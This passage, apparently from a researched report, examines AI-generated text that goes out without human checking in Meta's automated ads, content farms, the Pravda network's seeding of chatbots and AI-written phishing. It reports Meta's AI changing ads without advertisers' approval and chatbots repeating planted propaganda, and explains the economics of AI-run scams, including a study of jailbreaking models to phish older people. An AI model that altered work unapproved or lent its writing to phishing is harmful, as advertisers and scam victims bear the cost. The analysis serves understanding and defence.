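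Meta's evidence covers only networks that the company caught, so behavioural detection would look successful even if it missed most of the others. Meta expects agents to change the contest and says the defenders' period of advantage is "likely not indefinite". Kyle Crichton of CSET told The New York Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users, and behavioural detection depends on telling the two apart.

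The accounts that Two Six Technologies studied had also begun to post more slowly, and the company believes the operators were partly trying to avoid platforms' bot detection. When an account posts less often, each bad post makes up a larger share of its output, and losing the account wastes months of posting. Behavioural detection may therefore give operators a reason to go back to checking what their models write.

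## Advertising text written and tested by machine

Meta removes covert networks from Facebook and Instagram, but it also offers paying advertisers tools that write their ads and choose who sees them. Unlike most propagandists, an advertiser can count the sales each ad brings in, so software can choose among many versions without anyone judging the wording. Clicks and sales don't directly show whether a claim is true, but a company that sells under its own name usually has more to lose from a false claim than an anonymous account does.

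### How an automated campaign works

Advantage+ is Meta's set of tools for handing most decisions in a campaign to software. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, describes how it divides the work, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The advertiser supplies a goal such as sales, a budget, a country, and materials such as pictures and text.
2. The software combines the materials into different versions of the ad, and may generate new wording or images. At its launch in August 2022, the system could test up to 150 combinations.
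3. When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, one model narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands, and another ranks those.
4. The platform records who clicks and, where it can, who buys.
5. Versions that do well get more of the budget, and the others fade out.

The advertiser has little control over the middle steps. It can require a location and a minimum age, but anything else it enters about the audience is only a suggestion. Excluding even one placement, such as Messenger, takes the whole campaign out of the automated tier.

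Measuring responses takes a lot of data. Suppose 3.1 percent of viewers click on one version and 3.3 percent on another. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 124,000 views of each version to tell them apart. Many small advertisers never buy that many, so the platform has to rely partly on what it has learned from other companies' ads.

A small campaign can establish little about which version of an ad sells better. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) describes a month-long test in which the agency Edge Marketing ran an ad with and without a generated background. The generated version got twice the spending and made five sales, while the original made none. If both versions sold equally well per dollar, the generated one would still make all five sales about 13 percent of the time. Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing said she would not draw a broad conclusion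 from the test.

Even with more data, the measurement would not show whether an ad is true. A shop that has cut the prices of only some of its shoes by 40 percent might test the ads "40% off selected shoes" and "40% off all shoes". If the second, which is false, gets more clicks, a system that counts clicks will favour it. Counting sales helps somewhat, because many misled shoppers will leave when they see the real price. It helps much less with claims that buyers can't check even after using the product, such as that a pill protects their memory.

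The advertiser may not learn which wording worked. Rijo (2026), in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*, reports that the agency Brainlabs says Meta's AI-made ads can improve results, but the lessons stay inside Meta's system.

### Training a model on clicks

The platform can also use past clicks to train the model that writes the text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for Text Generation, a feature that suggests new versions of an ad the advertiser has written. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely.

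The scores came from a second model, called a reward model. Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture, title and audience, so Meta could pair up ads that differed only in their wording. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as the better one. The reward model learned to give each text a score *r* such that the chance of text A beating text B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

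where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A text that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 percent of the time.

Meta then trained a small version of its Llama 2 model to write texts with high scores, and called the result AdLlama. The training objective subtracted two penalties from the score, one for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour and one for length. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long.

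The ten-week trial, from February to April 2024, included 34,849 US advertisers and about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per hundred views. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The trial compared two models, so it does not show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

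The training objective does not measure truth. The penalty for drifting from the original model may have indirectly helped accuracy, since that model had learned to rewrite the advertiser's own text. Jiang and colleagues note that a model trained this way may neglect creativity or the advertiser's instructions about tone, but their main results cover clicks and the number of ads, not accuracy. El and Zou's simulated sales pitches, described earlier, became slightly less accurate after similar training.

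AdLlama's text still went through a human check, because an advertiser had to select each suggestion before it could run. Advertisers could use at most five versions of an ad. Those with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions more, but the difference doesn't show how carefully advertisers read them.

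### What Meta and Google have automated

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to let brands create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. A brand could supply a product image and a budget, and Meta's AI would produce the ad, according to Reuters' *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports* (2025). Marketing Dive reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described a similar aim to investors.

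Meta has delivered much of this, but in separate pieces. Software can already handle targeting, placement, budgets and many changes to an ad's text and pictures. In June 2026, Meta was still trialling a tool that covers the whole creative process, from strategy to testing, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists several more features that Meta was testing in October. Meta also offered a studio for making different versions of the same video (MediaPost, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*, 2026). On 9 November, Rijo reported that Meta had not yet added its image generator, Muse Image, to the Advantage+ creative tools.

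Meta's marketing chief said in June that more than 8 million advertisers used its generative tools. Advantage+ was bringing in revenue at a rate of $75 billion a year in the second quarter, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. That was about three tenths of Meta's total revenue at the time. But the figure includes ads that people wrote and Meta's software only distributed, so it is a poor measure of the volume of generated text.

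Google's Performance Max campaigns, launched in 2021, similarly take an advertiser's goal, budget and materials and assemble ads for Google Search, YouTube, Gmail and other services. AI Max, a 2025 option for search campaigns, can write new headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's website and existing ads. At launch, advertisers had to opt in to AI Max, but opting in also switched on text generation unless they turned it off. They could remove individual lines but did not have to approve each one before it ran.

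Meta's approval rules vary by feature. AdLlama's suggestions needed approval, and ads that developers create with Meta's command-line tool also need it, staying paused until the user is ready (Meta, 2026). Meta makes many other changes unless the advertiser opts out. Harangi told Gray that Meta applies some of them to ads that were running before the feature existed. Another default, which lets people browse products from within an ad, took effect in existing ads on 28 October (Rijo, 2026, *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28*).

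Approving every version of an ad may soon be impractical. Meta planned to have its system assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time from product data, such as the name and price. Nobody can read those ads in advance, though a person can check the data and the rules. Meta now lets developers set limits on AI agents across many advertising accounts at once (Meta, 2026).

Live conversations get even less supervision. PPC Land reports that more than a million businesses use Meta Business Agent, which answers customers' questions, recommends products and completes sales on WhatsApp and Messenger. Each business decides when a person should take over, and until then the agent's replies go out unchecked. These businesses sell under their own names and have customers who can complain.

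### Changes that advertisers did not approve

The best-known failure involved REI, an American outdoor retailer. Meta enrolled REI in an image tool without the retailer's knowledge, and the tool altered a photograph of a bicycle in an Instagram ad. The altered bicycle had two sets of handlebars (OECD, *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash*, 2026). The image circulated for about a week in June 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). REI publicly blamed Meta and left the programme.

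Business Insider interviewed eight advertisers and agency executives about similar problems. In its summary of that investigation, the agency Common Thread Collective mentions a pyjama dress that became a separate shirt and trousers, and men who appeared in an ad for a women's networking group.

These examples are all images, and there is less evidence about text. Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, told Gray that one common problem is a text variation that changes the meaning of an offer, but he did not name a particular ad. Misleading wording is less likely to be mocked online than an image of a strange bicycle, and if each version reaches only some customers, few people can compare them. Such errors may therefore be more common than the public examples suggest.

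Some changes that advertisers haven't approved are accurate. In November, the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen found that Meta could take discounts from a shop's website and show them in the shop's ads, even if the shop had turned promotions off in the ad it copied. Shops can stop this in a separate settings menu (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*). A fact-check would not have caught these discounts, because they were real, but a shop may have good reasons not to advertise a discount to everyone.

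The review rule from the first section shows why agencies have started to check these versions by hand. Suppose an employee paid $40 an hour takes 30 seconds to read each version, one version in a hundred contains a wrong offer, and the employee catches 90 percent of these errors. Checking saves money if a wrong offer costs the advertiser more than about $37. Honouring a mistaken $10 discount for four customers would cost $40.

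An advertiser can reduce the checking by approving the parts of an ad and letting software combine them. Ten headlines, five pictures and three descriptions make 150 combinations, but someone has to check only 18 items. Gold recommends roughly this arrangement. He considers Meta very good at deciding which approved ad to show to whom, but not yet reliable enough to decide what a brand should say. Approving the parts does not prevent every error, and Gold has seen a crop hide an approved disclaimer. He and David Halter, of the advertising group Dentsu, complained that checking can take up the time AI saves in production.

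The rule also depends on the errors harming whoever decides whether to check for them. Meta sets the defaults on its platforms, but advertisers suffer most of the harm when a change goes wrong. Meta does lose something if advertisers become annoyed, and one agency, Exverus, pulled live ads to remove AI changes. But Meta still has less reason than advertisers to require approval by default, especially if the changes raise average results.

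### Who answers for a false claim

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. An ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, does not have to prove intent. The Lanham Act lets competitors sue over false or misleading advertising. States have their own consumer protection laws, and additional rules apply to ads for products such as medicines and investments.

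The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, which for health claims usually means scientific evidence. If a model adds that a cream heals eczema and nobody has evidence for it, the claim can break the law even if it later proves true. Such a claim resembles bullshit as Fisher defines it, a factual claim that nothing has checked for truth.

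The law is much less strict about vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, than about factual claims. A café can call its coffee the best in town without a taste test. The argument that accuracy matters little in marketing is therefore right about only some of the text in an ad. A nonsensical generated slogan about feeling great costs the advertiser little, but an error in a generated price, ingredient or medical benefit can be expensive. A model that rewrites slogans to get more clicks may turn vague praise into a factual claim.

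The advertiser is normally responsible for the claims in an ad, even if a machine wrote them. An agency can also be liable if it helped make the ad and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. Courts have tended to reject companies' attempts to blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

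Meta's new terms for advertisers took effect on 30 October 2026. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) gives Adweek's reading of the terms, which make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, including features that Meta switches on itself. The earlier terms also held advertisers responsible, but described the AI tools as something they chose to use. An advertiser who disagrees with the new terms can stop using Meta's products for business.

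A contract like this mainly determines who pays when Meta and an advertiser disagree. It does not bind the FTC or a customer who never signed it. Meta's stronger protection in the US is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields platforms from liability for what other people publish on them, but not for content they help to create. A court considered how this might apply to generated ads in a ruling summarised in the *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the US law firm Katten. The court imagined scammers asking Meta's tool for an ad promising huge weekly returns, and the tool responding with new slogans of its own. It becomes harder for Meta to argue that someone else wrote an ad as Meta's software supplies more of the wording.

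Fraudulent advertisers fear the law much less than REI does, because they expect to disappear before anyone sues. They are also a large part of the market. Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Legal liability therefore encourages human checks mainly at companies that regulators and customers can find.

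Some newer laws require disclosure, whether or not an ad is accurate. Since about June 2026, New York has required ads to disclose synthetic performers and has set penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The law covers artificial people, so it does not require a label on an ad with only generated text. Compliance with disclosure rules may be poor. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged 3,379 Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands as containing AI-made media, and only two of the files disclosed it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*. Detection software makes mistakes, and not every flagged file needed a label, so the number of violations is unknown.

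### AI-made political ads in the 2026 midterms

In the US, false-advertising law generally does not cover political campaigns, whose speech has stronger constitutional protection. Federal law forbids broadcasters from censoring candidates' own ads. A politician can sue for defamation, but has to show that the ad's sponsor knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. If people checked ads mainly because of legal risk, campaigns would be among the first to stop checking.

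Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The increase is so large partly because spending in the 2024 cycle was at most about $62,000.

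By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 percent of the videos carried no disclosure of AI use (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) partly blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

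Someone may still have checked an ad that has no label. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 promoting each of the 220 ads, and an hour of a lawyer's time at $500 would add less than a tenth of one percent to that. People commissioned these ads, and with so much money at stake, someone almost certainly watched each one before it ran. If an ad contains a false claim, the sponsor probably wanted it or did not mind it.

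The midterm figures are therefore evidence that campaigns accept AI-made video and often don't label it, but they provide very little evidence about unchecked text. They also measure money spent on promotion, so generated posts or emails that cost almost nothing to send would hardly affect the total, even if a campaign sent millions.

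## Websites filled with generated articles

A content farm is a website that publishes cheap articles in bulk to earn advertising revenue. Content farms existed long before language models, but their owners had to pay writers or copy other people's work. With a model, they can publish thousands of new articles for a few dollars.

### What an article has to earn

Many content farms sell space through programmatic advertising, in which software chooses an ad for each visitor as the page loads. If a site earns *R* dollars per thousand views and an article costs *k* dollars to produce, the article pays for itself after

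1,000 × *k* / *R* views.

The newsletter AI in Disguise assumes that *R* is $2, a rough figure because rates vary with the country, the subject and the number of ads. For *k*, an article costs about 0.1 cents to generate with the cheapest models mentioned earlier. DoubleVerify, a company that detects advertising fraud, found that a network it calls AutoBait paid 4 cents for each generated image.

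| Article | Cost | Views needed at $2 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | $0.001 | 1 |
| Generated text and one image | $0.041 | 21 |
| The same, with a one-minute check at $4 an hour | $0.108 | 54 |
| The same, with half an hour of fact-checking at $20 an hour | $10.04 | about 5,000 |

AutoBait spent more per article because some ran to 56 illustrated slides, which cost about $2.24 in total. But each slide could carry eight ads that refreshed every few seconds, so a visitor who kept reading was worth far more than one ordinary page view. The network had more than 200 sites, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). Its operators used web addresses that already had a history and some traffic, including one tied to a financial blogger who had died.

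A site earns money when the ad appears, before the reader has had time to doubt the article, so its income doesn't depend on whether the article is true. *Watch Out*, from the news-site rating company NewsGuard, reports, for example, that AT&T, Adobe and Grubhub unintentionally helped to fund the false 2024 story that Haitian migrants in Ohio were eating pets.

Accuracy matters less to a site that can keep getting new readers from Google's recommendations, because it doesn't need earlier readers to come back. In France, the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie tracked visits to AI-generated sites that had done well on Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, report that these sites had 15.7 million visitors in October 2025, about a quarter of the population. Visitors spent an average of 25 seconds on a page,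 compared with 68 seconds on ordinary news sites, and 77 percent had been on a Google service just before.

An invented story may even earn more than a true one, because it can be as alarming as the publisher likes. In *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), Jean-Marc Manach, the French journalist who identified these sites, says Discover recommended generated stories claiming that banknotes would disappear and that the government would take money from savings accounts to finance the war in Ukraine.

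The sites in the French study served about 4.4 million pages a day. At $2 per thousand pages, they would earn about $8,700 a day, or $3.2 million a year. The largest publisher reached nearly half of the visitors. Manach's belief that at least two owners have become millionaires is therefore plausible. But the study covered only 251 of the 8,900 sites he had found by then, chosen because they had succeeded on Discover. Most of the others probably earn very little.

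### How many sites there are

NewsGuard found 49 such sites in spring 2023, when its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. By March 2026 it had found 3,006 in 16 languages, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. NewsGuard counts a site only if it contains a substantial amount of AI-generated content, looks like the work of human journalists and does not clearly disclose its use of AI. There must also be strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in its articles.

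The last criterion makes NewsGuard's list one of the few counts of sites with unchecked output, but the list leaves out sites whose operators delete such messages. The Decoder reports that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year requires only about 125 a month, so either growth had accelerated or NewsGuard had become better at finding sites. NewsGuard had just started using a detector made by Pangram Labs, which may explain part of the increase.

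Manach's count is much higher because it includes sites that are only partly AI-generated. According to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), it grew from 70 sites in early 2024 to more than 15,000 in French alone by July 2026. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them.

Academic studies have usually measured the prevalence of AI text rather than counting content farms. Hanley and Durumeric's 2024 study is an early example. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) summarises such work as finding that AI-modified text was becoming more common at mainstream outlets and was especially common on misinformation sites. Later studies have sampled the whole web, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of roughly monthly snapshots.

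Two 2026 studies of this archive reached very different figures. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a Pangram detector on 10,000 English pages from July and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent. The share was 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a machine-readable date. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by people.

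Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the same detector and a second one on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, then corrected for false alarms and missed AI text. They estimated that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Among English-language pages, the figure was 33 percent, more than three times the Pew Research Center's 10 percent.

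Correcting for missed text can't easily explain the whole gap. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages to turn a true 33 percent into a measured 10 percent. The studies also prepared the pages differently. Visokay and colleagues analysed only the main text of each page and left out pages where it was shorter than 500 characters, which probably raised their figure.

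Neither study shows how much of this text went online unchecked, since a business owner may read every word a model writes. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) came closer by looking for whole sites on which most of the prose is machine-written. It combined a detector's scores for 15 pages per site, which reduced the share of human-written sites wrongly flagged to 0.12 percent. It flagged 20.9 percent of sites that first appeared in the archive in early 2026, compared with 2.0 percent in late 2022. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed all 67 test sites that the researchers built with an updated commercial tool in September 2026.

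About 80 percent of the flagged sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 percent of the others. Many belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, rather than content farms. Others plainly had no editor. On one site, every car-maintenance guide published after ChatGPT's release began with a stray marker that models put before computer code. Another 18 sites, whose ad revenue all went to the same account, had over 290,000 posts on narrow subjects such as eggs. At 0.1 cents per post, the text would have cost about $290 to generate, while checking each post for one minute would have taken more than 4,800 hours.

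Some sites don't need readers. He and Govindan found 32 that had no ads and existed to link to other sites, which paid for the links to raise their own search rankings. An error in an article on one of these sites matters only if it affects how a search engine treats the page.

### Google's rule against scaled content abuse

Google's rules could make this kind of publishing more expensive, since so much of the traffic comes from Google. In March 2024 Google banned "scaled content abuse", which is producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Search Engine Roundtable lists examples that include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value, and creating multiple sites to hide the scale of the operation. The rule applies whether a person or a machine wrote the pages. Sites that break it can rank lower or disappear from the results.

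Google expected this and other changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40 percent, and later put the reduction at 45 percent. Both figures are Google's own, but *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* provides some outside evidence from an experiment with twenty sites filled with AI-written articles. At first, 28 percent of the sites' pages ranked in the top 100 results for some search. By the third month, 3 percent did. The sites received 1,381 clicks in 16 months, which would have earned less than $3 at $2 per thousand clicks. The experiment had no human-written sites for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the rule and how much to the difficulty any new site has in keeping a high ranking.

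The French audience figures suggest that such sites could still reach readers through Discover more than a year after the rule was introduced. Google told Waugh that it keeps "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of the feed. That may be true, but the small share that gets through can still reach millions of people.

An operator whose site is removed loses roughly what it costs to start another. 404 Media paid $365.63 in 2024 for an automated news site, which published 53 articles in one day. At $2 per thousand views, the site would need about 183,000 views to recover that sum. Most content farms may never get that many, so a high risk of removal should deter a careful investor. But a site that does well on Discover can earn the money back in weeks or even days, and Waugh reports that operators often move to new addresses after exposure.

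The rule also gives operators little reason to check facts, because it targets useless pages published in bulk. A site full of accurate but pointless articles can break it, while one false story on an otherwise useful site may not.

Publicity can be more effective when the owner is a named company. Brown Brothers Media, which buys struggling news sites and fills them with AI-generated articles, stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by the news site Futurism, though the halt might be temporary (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*).

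### Two failures at established publishers

Publishers with reputations to protect also use generated text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classified about 9 percent of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. Those articles were 8.2 times more likely than the rest to contain invented claims. Such errors got past editors in two well-known cases.

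In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing short guides to personal finance drafted by an AI tool. CNET said its editors reviewed and fact-checked each one. In January 2023 Futurism drew attention to the articles and their mistakes. One article stated that a deposit of $10,000 at 3 percent interest would earn $10,300 in a year, rather than $300. CNET re-examined all 77 articles and corrected 41.

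CNET's editors still checked the articles, but they did it badly. Even if every draft had contained an error, the editors fixed only 36 articles, or 47 percent, well enough that they needed no later correction. Some of the later corrections were minor, but an editor who did the sum would have noticed that the $10,300 was wrong.

The guides may have seemed too routine to need that much attention. They explained standard terms for people arriving from search engines, and CNET's owner, Red Ventures, was used to automating such work. Search Engine Land quotes a report that the company had used software nicknamed "Mortgotron" for mortgage stories for at least a year and a half. Such software typically puts figures into fixed sentences, so it can't invent facts as a language model can. Editors who had learned to trust it may have trusted the language model too much. CNET paused the programme, and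 Wikipedia's editors later downgraded the site as a source.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that nobody there had checked. Ten of its 15 books did not exist, although the list attributed them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. The list was part of a supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, and the Philadelphia Inquirer also ran it. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had compiled the list with a chatbot and admitted that he had not checked the result.

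Buscaglia, King Features and both newspapers each had a chance to catch the mistake. The Sun-Times did not normally review syndicated supplements, because it assumed that the supplier had edited them. The paper had also lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts that spring, and checking a list of beach reads in a supplement must have seemed a poor use of the remaining editors' time.

The cost of checking does not justify the decision, though, because looking up 15 titles takes perhaps eight minutes, or about $5 at $40 an hour. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia. The Sun-Times, which also became a standard example of careless use of AI, apologised and did not charge subscribers for the supplement. The editors had judged the risk by the importance of the subject, but readers blamed the newspaper because its name was on the page.

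### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes a large number of articles for few readers. It had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the copy of a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database. That is about 66 articles per site per day. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Unlike CopyCop, which rewrites the news, the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

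With so few readers, an error does the operators almost no harm, but what they gain from the sites is less obvious. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles were intended for chatbots. If enough copies of a claim are online, a developer may include them in a model's training text, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web. Researchers call doing this deliberately "LLM grooming".

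In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much lower rates. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok in April 2025, repeating each one from Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting as disinformation some answers that had flagged a claim.

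Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to narrow questions, such as ones about details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia that only Pravda stories mentioned. The chatbots had better sources on widely reported subjects.

The lower rates are probably closer to what ordinary users see, but the study is small. Its 416 answers cover only 13 questions, so a different selection could have changed the result considerably. Alyukov and colleagues also argue that successful grooming would produce citations across all types of question, but a propagandist who understood data voids would target them, so finding a void does not rule out deliberate seeding. Lawfare treats some failures as accidents and others as the result of such seeding, and Alyukov and colleagues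 acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose.

Later tests have not settled the question. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) repeated some of NewsGuard's questions. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims as false and linked to fact-checkers, but the writer called the test anecdotal. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that people had also cited the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes X users add to misleading posts. Chatbots could pick up the network's claims indirectly through those links.

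A test in October 2026 suggests that propagandists may not need millions of pages to get into a chatbot's answers. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. About half of the answers, 19 in all, cited a network of sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published just 16 stories, all about the same candidate. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

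Few other outlets write in detail about a House candidate's plans, so the sites filled a data void. The comparison with Pravda is loose, because NPR asked about exactly the subjects the sites covered and nobody knows who runs the sites. But one person could read 16 articles in about an hour. If a few well-chosen pages can get into a chatbot's answers, an operator who wants that has time to check every page.

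## Scams and phishing messages

Scammers send messages that nearly everyone ignores. If only one recipient in ten thousand would pay, a badly written email loses the scammer almost nothing, because its recipient would probably have ignored a good one too. Scammers also rarely have a reputation to protect. Most of the labor has traditionally come after someone replies, when a person has to spend hours or weeks answering. Language models can now write both the first message and the later replies.

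### Why an implausible email can pay

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers who offer strangers a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, which many readers already associate with scams. Of the emails catalogued on one website, 51 percent named Nigeria and 34 percent named another West African country. Herley suggested that the absurd story helps the scammer by putting off people who would have become suspicious later. People who reply but never pay, whom he calls false positives, take up the scammer's time.

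Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, among those the scammer corresponds with. Let *G* be the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays. Answering everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If 1 percent would pay, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer sends a million emails. A plausible email gets 2,000 replies, and 20 of those people eventually pay $1,000 each. An absurd one gets 100 replies and 10 payments.

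| Cost of handling one reply | Profit from the plausible email | Profit from the absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (a person) | −$20,000 | $8,000 |
| $5 | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| $0.10 (a model) | $19,800 | $9,990 |

A plausible scam email brings in twice as many victims as an absurd one, but it loses money if a person answers the replies. If a language model answers them, the plausible email earns about twice as much as the absurd one. The plausible email becomes the more profitable of the two when answering a reply costs less than about $5.26.

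By this reasoning, an error that makes an email less convincing can even help a scammer who answers replies by hand. Once a model answers them, the same error loses sales, though only about one cent per email sent in this example. A human check is clearly worth making when all million emails use the same text, because it only has to be done once. Checking every email would cost more than it saves if a model words each one differently.

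Herley offered an explanation and did not test it on real campaigns. Scammers may simply copy stories that seem to have worked for others.

### Tailored phishing with and without a human check

Phishing messages appear to come from a trustworthy sender so that the reader will open a link or give away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, which used to take a lot of work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could do that work alone. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the study was about phishing. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

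| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted so that email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by a model, with no human check | 54% |
| Researched and written by a model, with a human check | 56% |

The checkers corrected the research on the recipient in 8 percent of cases and the text in 48 percent. Three quarters of the text edits were minor, such as changing a word or two. The check took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email, compared with about 34 minutes to research and write one by hand. The automated version cost about four cents.

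The two-point gain from the check is smaller than the change one person's click would make. Fourteen clicks in each of two groups, one of 26 people and one of 25, would produce these percentages. But an experiment with groups this small could easily miss a real difference of 20 points, so it does not show that the check was useless.

If the gain is two points, getting one more click means checking 50 emails, which takes over two hours. At the $4 an hour used earlier, that click costs about $9, while another click from unchecked emails costs about 7 cents. So a scammer with plenty of targets does better to skip the check and send more emails. The calculation is different for a scammer trying to deceive one company's finance director, who can't be replaced with another target if the email fails. Such targets can be valuable. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically trick a company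 into sending them a payment, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI.

As a rough measure of usable output, Heiding and colleagues also judged that 96 percent of the model's emails in the experiment needed at most small changes of wording, compared with 25 percent in a similar exercise in 2023. They were grading their own tool, but the increase is plausible because models improved a great deal in that year.

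The click rates do not apply to ordinary inboxes, because participants were expecting emails related to their interests. A click also does not mean that anything was stolen. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have seen the message, which would lower the click rates. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites industry reports that give click rates of 54 percent for AI-enabled phishing campaigns and 12 percent for traditional ones. These figures match the rates in this one small experiment, which suggests that they came from it.

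A follow-up study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), found much lower click rates. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11 percent) clicked, a rate of 4.5 percent per email. The emails were based on templates rather than research on each recipient, and getting several within a few days may have made people cautious. The study had no human-written emails for comparison.

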